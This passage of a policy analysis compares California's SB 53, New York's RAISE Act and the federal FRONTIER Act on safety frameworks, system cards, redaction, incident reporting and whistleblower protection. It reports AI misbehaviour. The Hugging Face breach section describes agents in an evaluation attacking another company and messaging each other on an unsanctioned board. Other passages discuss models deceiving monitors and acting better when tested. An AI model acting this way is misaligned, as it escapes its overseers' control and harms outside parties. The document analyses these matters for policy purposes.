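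The act requires more than "disclosure of intent", because a company can face a penalty for failing to carry out its published intentions. Outside audits could also make compliance easier to check. But neither penalties nor audits would fix a weak framework. If a developer adopted only OpenAI's tier 3 as its biological threshold, its model could help thousands of novices make a known pathogen without reaching that threshold. The framework would then require no extra safeguards, and an auditor would correctly report that the company had complied.

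The act puts some pressure on a developer that wants to set a low standard, because the developer must explain how it incorporates outside standards and industry best practices, and anyone can compare its explanation with its rivals'. OpenAI, for example, cites a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This pressure works only if journalists, customers or investors read the frameworks and care about the differences.

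Developers' main defense is the argument Anthropic made in 2025, that safety practices are still too new for the law to fix the right standard. The companies' own documents support this. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two months later, it had to clarify its newest definition of that threshold because readers could interpret "doubling the rate of progress" in two ways. If a legislature had put that definition in a statute, it would have had to pass an amendment to clarify it.

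There is also a political reason. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The need for flexibility is a convincing argument against writing a technical test into a statute, but a weaker one against setting any minimum at all. METR's imaginary developer always defines at least one tier beyond what its models can currently do, and lists the safeguards that each tier requires. A law could require both without choosing the tests or the safeguards, and neither requirement would become outdated when a new model appeared. The California Report also called for more than a list of topics, and Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers develop clear standards to guide what companies publish. SB 53 does not assign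 any official to write such standards for safety frameworks. New York comes closer, because its new oversight office will have broad rulemaking power and may add publication and reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster.

The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course: companies would still write their own frameworks, but an official would set the minimum requirements. The House of Representatives' July text would give the under secretary of commerce for AI security 180 days after enactment to issue these requirements for each listed topic, and would require a review at least once a year. Existing large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, about six months after the requirements were due. An agency can usually change a regulation faster than Congress can change a statute, so this approach seems better for standards that may soon need revision.

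The bill does not say how demanding the minimum requirements must be, so their effect would depend on the under secretary. The under secretary could require companies to state in advance which test results would stop a release, or could ask for little more than a paragraph on each topic. The bill's list of required topics also omits mitigations, so the under secretary could issue a complete set of requirements without setting any minimum for safeguards.

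## Reports on each model and what may be withheld

A safety framework describes how a company generally tests its models, while a transparency report gives the results for one model. SB 53 lets a developer publish the report on the day it releases the model, so the public may have no chance to read it beforehand.

### When a developer must publish

In AGORA's copy of the act, a frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes offering it to a few selected customers or posting its weights for download, but not using it only internally or giving it to outsiders only for testing. A developer's staff could therefore use a powerful model for months before the developer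 had to publish a report, although a large developer would have to send the state summaries of the risks.

The act does not define "substantial modification". Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to need a new report, so each company sets its own criterion. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they don't have to state a criterion.

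It is also unclear whether a change in safeguards counts as a modification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If a company released only the restricted form and lifted the restrictions a month later, the model would be more dangerous in practice, but the company could argue that the model was unmodified because its weights were the same.

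Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would require a new system card when a developer releases a model for general access with materially weaker safeguards than those on an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The proposal is otherwise narrower than SB 53, which requires a report on every new frontier model. If the safeguards are no weaker, the developer would need a new card only for a model that is materially more capable than all its earlier ones in at least one of the four priority risks.

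### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer must give its web address, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date. It must also list the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its safety framework
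- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model

A developer can include all of this in a system card instead of writing a separate document. New York's law uses California's language for these reports, according to Pozza and colleagues, and will apply from 1 January 2027.

The act sets no format or minimum level of detail for the summaries. A developer must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement but not what they concluded, and a developer that used no outside evaluators would comply by saying so.

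### A system card read against the list

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published its system card the same day. Anyone with access to the model can easily check basic facts in such a card, such as which languages the model supports, but the summaries of catastrophic risk are harder to verify.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and hacking. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but not with novel ones, which would be CB-2. It explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and still had several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can replace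 scarce human experts.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace the company's scientists and engineers, and its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low and refers readers to a longer report from August. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 in every hacking evaluation in the card, but Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities.

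The card also includes unflattering results. In one set of tests, Opus 5.5 without Anthropic's production safeguards refused malicious requests less often than any other model. In long conversations, it handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5 had. A company that wanted only to advertise its model would probably have left these results out. SB 53 might have allowed that, because neither result clearly concerns a catastrophic risk.

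Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organizations that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic describes external testing as consistent with its conclusion on AI research. METR (2026) gives a more limited account of its own part. It was not paid, had access to the model for ten business days, and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted the summary in the card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

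These conditions vary, and they affect how far readers can rely on the evaluation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before posting its findings. SB 53 does not specifically require a developer to disclose such terms, and readers know about these because METR published them.

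Anthropic reports that it gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. It also temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks that might let users misuse the model for hacking, which means that more harmless requests are blocked.

The following table sorts some of the card's main claims by how well someone outside the company could check them.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5 | What it rests on | What an outsider could check |
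|---|---|---|
| It is better than Opus 5 at coding | Evaluations before release | Most of it, by running both models on the same tasks |
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak | Tests of the safeguards | Part of it; an outsider can look for a jailbreak, but not finding one proves little |
| It can help with known weapons but not novel ones | A range of evaluations and the company's judgment | Very little, because the safeguards should block the relevant requests |
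| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development | Internal measures | Almost nothing without the company's records, although METR tested related abilities |
| The risk of catastrophic misalignment is low | The argument in the August report | The reasoning, but not most of the evidence from inside the company |

The claims that matter most for catastrophic risk are the hardest to check, but they are still useful to readers because Anthropic has committed to specific conclusions. If researchers later showed that Opus 5.5 could design a novel pathogen, anyone could point to the model's card and ask why the company's tests had missed this.

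Under Anthropic's June proposal, the company might not have had to publish this card. Anthropic reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biology, matched or slightly exceeded it on AI research, and had safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. A requirement to publish would therefore depend mainly on whether the model's advantage in hacking was "material".

### What a developer may remove

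SB 53 allows a developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The act does not require the developer to get redactions approved or to send the full text to the state, so the duty to keep a copy seems meant for later investigations. According to Pozza and colleagues, New York will permit redactions on the same main grounds, with its own rules on justification and record-keeping.

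A hypothetical biological evaluation shows why some redaction is necessary. A developer recruits 40 people with basic laboratory training and asks each of them to write a plan for producing a dangerous pathogen. Half of them can use a version of the developer's model that has no safeguards. Experts judge that nine of the 20 people with the model wrote a workable plan, compared with three of the 20 without it.

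The full record of this experiment would contain twelve workable plans, the experts' comments on the mistakes in the others, and the conversations in which the model was most helpful. Publishing it would give an attacker better help than the model could, because the experts would have separated the good advice from the bad. It would also spoil the test, because future models might well train on anything posted online. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that an evaluation is valid only if its examples are not in the model's training data.

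The developer can still publish the size of the groups, the two success rates, how it chose the experts, and what result it had decided in advance to count as dangerous. With the numbers alone, a reader can calculate that if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The reader could not calculate this if the developer wrote only that the model gave "some assistance" to novices. The result is worrying but not conclusive, so a larger trial would be worth running. Publishing the numbers carries some risk, since an attacker could use them to work out which company's model is most worth stealing, but being able to judge the result seems worth that risk.

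Redactions for trade secrets are harder to assess. Suppose the developer withholds how it prompted the model, or how many attempts it allowed, because competitors could copy the technique. A model that fails a task on its first attempt may succeed within a hundred, so a reader without these details cannot tell whether a low score means the model is safe. The developer might have a genuine commercial reason for the omission, but it also avoids criticism if the test was weak.

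SB 53's use of the word "summary" creates a larger gap in disclosure than its redaction rules do. A summary always leaves something out, and the law requires a developer to justify only what it redacts. If a company ran twelve tests and described ten, a reader would see no redactions and might never know about the other two. The company could be penalized if the missing results made the summary misleading, but only if someone found out about them.

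Anthropic's June proposal sets a better test for its periodic risk reports. Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as they would if they knew everything the developer knows. The test covers omissions as well as redactions. Only someone who has seen both versions can apply it, so under the proposal an independent evaluator would receive the unredacted report and be asked to comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate.

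METR has already worked in roughly this way. Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, and a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version's content. METR promised to publish a new review if any changes in the update materially affected its opinions.

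### Risk reports between releases

A report published at release describes what the developer knew then. Users may later find new jailbreaks or connect the model to tools that make it more capable. SB 53 does not require the developer to update its report when this happens. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 after publication and listed the changes, which included a fix to a figure caption, but the act does not clearly require even corrections like these.

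Small steps can also add up. If each of five successive models were 10 percent more capable than the one before, the fifth would be 61 percent more capable than the model they started from:

1.1^5 ≈ 1.61

A company could truthfully describe each of these models as only modestly better than the one before, so it might not have to publish a card for any of them under the trigger in Anthropic's proposal.

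The proposal would therefore also require a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover all the models a developer offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. For each of the four priority risks, the developer would describe what its models can do and what has changed since the last report. It would explain how someone could use those abilities to cause a catastrophe, or how a model could cause one itself, and which safeguards are meant to prevent this. It would then estimate the remaining risk. Neither California nor New York requires a periodic public report like this. Including internal models matters most, since SB 53 requires no public report on a model the company has not deployed.

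Anthropic already publishes such reports voluntarily. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the discussion of misalignment alone takes about 60 pages and is organized as an argument with eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and so behave better in tests than in use. This format is more useful than a list of scores because a critic can accept the measurements and still show that a claim does not follow from them. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is hardly independent because Anthropic makes Claude.

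At the current pace, six months is a long time between full assessments. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and released Opus 5.5 three weeks later. On a strict six-month schedule, the next full assessment after August would be due in February 2027. The proposal relies on system cards to update the assessment in the meantime and notes that reports may have to become more frequent if progress accelerates.

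### Whether disclosure informs anyone

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose by checking whether each company provides the information on a list of indicators. According to Shen and colleagues, ten of the indicators concern training data, including the size of the dataset and whether it contains copyrighted or personal data. The low scores from 2024 that the California Report cites predate SB 53, so they can serve only as a baseline for the law's effects. They also don't measure compliance, because a company can fully comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about its training data.

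An index like this can show which company publishes more, but not whether the information is useful. Shen and colleagues make this criticism and extend it to disclosure laws. Their paper covers rules on training data, mainly California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act, not catastrophic risk. They identify three gaps between what such laws are supposed to achieve and what they actually achieve, and each has a parallel in the frontier laws.

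A law can fail to require the information needed for its purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes copyrighted material, but a novelist who wants to know whether it includes her novel would need to search the dataset. SB 53 has a milder version of this problem. A summary of results may be enough if the law's purpose is to alert outsiders to a danger the company itself has found, but it is often too little if the purpose is to let them judge whether a model is dangerous.

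Enforcement is another gap. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. When the Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, it found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped using random sampling to verify labels, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions against misleading ones. False claims about AI may be even harder to detect, because a government laboratory can buy a can of soup and test it, but it can't buy the version of a model without safeguards that a developer used in its biological tests. SB 53 has an advantage over AB 2013, which doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency and would probably rely on a general consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

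Finally, customers may not act on the information they receive. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do little to stop predatory lending. Even customers who understand a disclosure need an alternative to switch to, and Shen and colleagues doubt that one exists if every developer trains on much the same data. For catastrophic risk, customers also have less reason to switch. A company that buys access to a model to write software gains little by choosing a safer one, because most of the victims of a pathogen made with the model's help would be other people.

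Companies may also respond by writing worse documents. After American law required food labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for reporting too much than too little. An AI developer could likewise protect itself by listing every conceivable danger in a report so long that the serious ones are hard to find. Frank disclosure can also create legal risk. Shen and colleagues note that disclosing copyrighted training data can invite lawsuits, and a developer may worry that a victim's lawyer will later quote an alarming test result it published.

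The public doesn't have to read these reports itself. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to others. This already happens with system cards. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that the tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, leaving Anthropic to rely on impressions. He also compared two cards and asked why Claude Fable needed stricter biological safeguards if the similarly capable Opus 5 did not.

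Nobody could have made these specific criticisms without the cards. It is less clear that the criticisms change what companies do. Mowshowitz saw no sign that Anthropic was fixing its autonomy tests. Anthropic did give Opus 5.5 the same biological safeguards as Fable, but it may have had other reasons.

Intermediaries' work would be easier if companies reported in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI define their levels of biological risk differently, so a reader cannot easily tell which company's model is more dangerous. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website where all companies covered by a law submit their disclosures. The EU already has a template for summaries of training data. A template for frontier models could require the number of participants in each test, the comparison group, the threshold set in advance and how long outside evaluators had, without revealing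 anything that would help an attacker. SB 53 prescribes no such template, but New York's new office could probably create one through its rulemaking power.

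## Reporting incidents and risks from internal use

Anyone can read a transparency report, but developers give some information only to the government. Under SB 53, they must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Large developers must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Publishing either document in full could help attackers by revealing, for example, how someone got past a company's security.

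### What counts as a critical safety incident

AGORA's copy of the act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

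The clauses on weights and loss of control apply only if someone is injured, though one minor injury is enough. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a developer's best model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result. The developer might never find out about the injury, because the intelligence service would not disclose how it was using the model.

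The clause on catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives expert-level help to someone who releases a nerve agent and seriously injures 30 people. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the developer could argue that no such risk has materialized. California could reply that the release might have injured hundreds, and that the 30 injuries are harm from that risk. If the developer is right, it doesn't have to report the attack, because nobody tampered with the weights, and the model didn't escape control or deceive its developer.

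The clause on catastrophic risk can also cover an event that hurts nobody, such as an unsupervised cyberattack that destroys more than $1 billion in property. Only the deception clause covers events that cause no harm at all. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which makes sense because researchers provoke such behavior in order to study it. If a model hides its actions from a monitoring program during ordinary work, the developer has to report this only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.

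The FRONTIER Act, whose July text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), has the same four kinds of incident but removes the injury requirement from the clauses on weights and loss of control. This small change in wording would make many more events reportable:

| Event | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act, July text (introduced) |
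|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable |
| An employee opens a file of weights without permission | Not reportable | Reportable, if read literally |
| A model escapes its developer's control and injures one person | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model escapes control, but the developer stops it before anyone is hurt | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies | Reportable |
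| A model deceives its developer during ordinary work | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same, but it may also be a loss of control |
| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit deception | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless it is also a loss of control |

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill defines "loss of control". The omission matters more in the federal bill, where a developer's duty to report could depend on that phrase alone, than in SB 53, where a loss of control must be reported only if someone is hurt.

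### Deadlines and recipients

California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. New York will give them 72 hours, according to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk management, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same.

Two other bills in Congress have longer deadlines than New York's. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Moran introduced with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would allow 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

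| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | AGORA |
| SB 53, imminent danger | In force | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | AGORA |
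| RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that one has | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | IRMI |
| RAISE Act, imminent danger | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 24 hours | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | IRMI |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced | 72 hours | Learning enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new post | U.S. House of Representatives |
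| FRONTIER Act, imminent danger | Introduced | 24 hours | Discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A law enforcement agency with jurisdiction | U.S. House of Representatives |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced | 7 days | Discovering dangerous activity | Secretary of Commerce | Gladewater Mirror |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | 15 days | A covered incident | Department of Homeland Security | Broadband Breakfast |

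The event that triggers a reporting deadline can matter as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose an event counts as an incident under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. On 3 March, the developer sees logs with enough evidence for a reasonable belief that it has happened, but investigates for ten more days before it is sure. The FRONTIER Act would require a report by 6 March. The RAISE Act's deadline would probably be the same, although a developer might argue that the word "or" lets it wait until it has made a determination. Under SB 53, the deadline would be 18 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it saw the logs, or 28 March if it "discovered" the incident only when it was sure.

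California's 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it can miss an imminent threat. For example, a developer might learn that a thief has copied its weights and plans to use the model against a hospital the next day. Because nobody has been hurt yet, the theft is not an incident under SB 53, and neither the 24-hour nor the 15-day deadline applies. The act does not clearly require the developer to call the police. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft would be an incident, and the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

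Europe's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents by the type of harm. For example, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company's lawyers less reason to delay.

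A report filed within three days will often be incomplete or wrong, but waiting two weeks is worse if an attacker is still active, because the government cannot warn anyone about an attack it does not know of. SB 53 requires the first report to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. In California and New York, the developer may amend the report later. It therefore seems reasonable to prefer New York's three-day deadline, at least for incidents that have already injured someone.

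If a future federal law or guidance document has equivalent or stricter reporting rules, either state's office may designate it, and developers may then follow it instead of that state's rules. New York will still require developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it, IRMI notes. California's act has no such requirement, so its office could stop receiving reports directly.

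### What stays confidential

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York also exempts both kinds of document from its public-records law. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the under secretary.

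The public gets only a yearly overview. From 1 January 2027, California's office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due a year later. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers. If the office reviewed only two incidents in a year, it might have to describe them so vaguely that other companies could learn nothing from them.

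Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act's incident rules require a developer to warn its competitors, even those that may have the same weakness, or to notify the organization whose computers its model entered. If an agent read records on a foreign government's website without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to tell that government under either text, no matter how long the developer had known. Data protection or computer crime laws might require it, but they vary by country.

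### Summaries of risks from internal use

A model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. A model that writes code on the company's computers has more opportunity to get around its oversight than a chatbot on a customer's phone. An unreleased model may also be more capable than anything the public can use, and outsiders may not know it exists.

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. It may choose "another reasonable schedule" as long as it tells the office in writing. A developer could choose to report once a year, and the state, if it objected, would have to argue that this was unreasonable. New York's office will have to agree to any different schedule, as would the under secretary under the FRONTIER Act.

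Even quarterly summaries may arrive late. Suppose a developer sends them on 31 March and 30 June. It starts using a new model internally on 5 April, assesses the risks a week later and releases the model on 10 June. The public can read the transparency report on 10 June, but the state may not receive the internal-use summary until 30 June. The summaries are more useful when a company uses a model only internally for a long time, because they may then be the only regular account of its risks that outsiders receive.

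SB 53 does not specify what these summaries must contain at a minimum or how often a developer must assess the risks from internal use. A developer that completed no assessment in a given quarter would apparently have nothing to send, although it would still have to follow any commitments about assessments in its safety framework.

The act also gives the state few duties or powers over the summaries it receives. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but not their summaries. The provision that lets officials pass incident reports to other agencies does not cover summaries, and neither does the yearly overview. In principle, the office could legally file a summary unread even if it described a serious danger. New York's office will be able to share summaries with other government bodies, and the under secretary would have to review every one. California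 could fix this weakness without requiring developers to write anything more.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to "pursue advanced exploitation", and that it involved an unreleased OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

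A public disclosure does not count as a report to the Office of Emergency Services, and a report to the office could remain private. Whether OpenAI told any authority is separate from whether SB 53 required it to. The legal question depends on how the definitions apply. The following analysis assumes that the model was above the compute threshold.

The clause on weights probably does not apply. Hugging Face hosts many models, but a developer must report only incidents that concern its own frontier models, and the act also requires an injury. The clause on catastrophic risk does not seem to apply either. SB 53's list of events includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one did not cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

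The attack looks more like a loss of control, since OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to attack another company. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no indication that the breach hurt anyone.

The remaining clause concerns deception. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. California could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by doing this and by attacking a real company. OpenAI could answer that getting around a barrier is not the same as deceiving the people who built it. The clause also requires the behavior to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which an attack on a real company by a large group of agents arguably does.

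OpenAI and California could also disagree about the exclusion for evaluations. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because it designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, and the agents hacked. California could reply that the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, not tests of hacking skill. California's reading seems closer to the wording, but it helps California's case only if the agents' conduct was deceptive. On balance, SB 53 does not clearly require a report of this breach. If it does, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August.

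OpenAI's duty to report would be clearer if the FRONTIER Act were law. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control", and the bill's clause on loss of control does not require injury or exclude tests. OpenAI could still argue that it never lost control because it could shut the agents down. If that argument failed, it would have had to report to the under secretary by 23 July at the latest, and earlier if it already had grounds for a reasonable belief before 20 July.

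Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but their bill might not cover the breach. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to systems offered to third parties. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Excluding tests is reasonable while their effects stay inside the laboratory, but makes little sense once a model has entered someone else's computers.

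### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

SB 53's definition leaves out most near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. This conflicts with the legislature's findings, which say that timely reporting keeps authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" and helps the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. An agent that breaks into a real company is evidence of such a capability whether or not anyone is hurt. If the state hears only about failures that caused harm, it will learn of some weaknesses too late to prevent it.

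The internal-use summaries partly fill the gap. A developer that assesses the risks of its internal models after a breach would have to summarize that assessment for the state, so the state would learn something about what went wrong. But the summary might arrive almost three months later, and a large developer could leave out details that an incident report would include.

A broad definition, however, could produce more reports than an office can read. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and in one task in a million an agent continues after a user tells it to stop. If each case counted as a loss of control, the company would have to file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. Nearly all would be trivial, and officials might overlook the few serious ones. A cautious company might also report every doubtful event to avoid a penalty. The more technical detail the government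 collected, the more a thief could learn by breaking into its files.

The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to this problem because it removes the injury test without defining loss of control. The under secretary could set the format of reports and require more information, but the bill does not clearly allow the official to exclude minor events. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is broader in some ways because it would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. Evidence that a model could attack critical infrastructure would be reportable even if the model had never done so. But the Commerce Department would set reporting thresholds after consulting developers, researchers and security experts, partly to avoid an unnecessary burden on industry, according to the Gladewater Mirror.

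A narrower rule could require developers to report the most worrying near misses without requiring a report every time an agent disobeys instructions. Thefts of a frontier model's weights and a model's unauthorized entry into another organization's systems are probably rare enough to report every time. Anthropic's private draft bill already has a clause similar to a reporting rule for unauthorized entry. Developers could describe less serious failures in their periodic summaries, where officials could look for patterns.

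Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined in November, would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further models with little human help. The July version already covers thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody, so the revision starts from a broader definition than California's. A clause on unauthorized access to outside systems would settle whether developers must report cases like the Hugging Face breach, but listing more incidents while leaving "loss of control" undefined would mostly increase the number of reports.

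## False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers write almost every document these laws require, so to enforce the laws, a state usually has to show that a developer lied or broke its own promises. Because most of the evidence is inside the company, SB 53 protects some of the employees who could reveal it.

### What a company may not say

In AGORA's copy of the act, frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For example, it would be false for a company to announce that its model could not help novices make a pathogen if its tests suggested that it could. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, such as claiming to have run every test in the framework after skipping two.

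Unlike the FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements, California's applies wherever a company makes them, so a false statement in an interview or a letter to an official could violate it. New York's amended act has the same ban, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

California excuses a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a safety claim without looking at the test results may be acting in good faith, but a court could still find the statement unreasonable.

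This defense covers only statements. A large developer must also follow its safety framework, and the act has no good-faith exception to that duty. If a company honestly misreads its framework and skips a test, it may be excused for saying that it complied, but skipping the test still violates the act.

Anthropic's 2025 outline was more lenient. Its ban on "intentionally false" statements suggests that a state would have to prove intent for at least some false claims. The outline included a 30-day right to cure, but did not specify when the 30 days start or whether some violations are too serious to qualify. A right to cure is reasonable for a missing web page but makes less sense for a skipped safety test, because a company could release the model, wait for the attorney general to notice, run the test within 30 days and pay nothing. SB 53 has no right to cure.

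Only California's attorney general may sue for SB 53's penalties, though customers, competitors and victims keep any claims they have under other laws.

### Which employees the law protects

Often only insiders know that a company left a test out of its published summary. SB 53 adds to their existing legal protection, but only for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition excludes contractors and outside evaluators, although the California Report had recommended protecting evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

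A covered employee may report a violation of the act. The employee may also report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Either report requires reasonable cause to believe that it is true. The act protects reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developer's own incident reports.

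Employees outside the safety team keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 53, but they may not be protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Suppose a company faithfully follows a safety framework that ignores a serious biological risk. SB 53 protects a safety evaluator who warns the attorney general about the risk, but an engineer who discovers it while preparing training data might not be protected, because the company may not have violated anything.

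The act prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees and from using contracts or policies to stop them from making these reports. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent notice at work or in writing every year.

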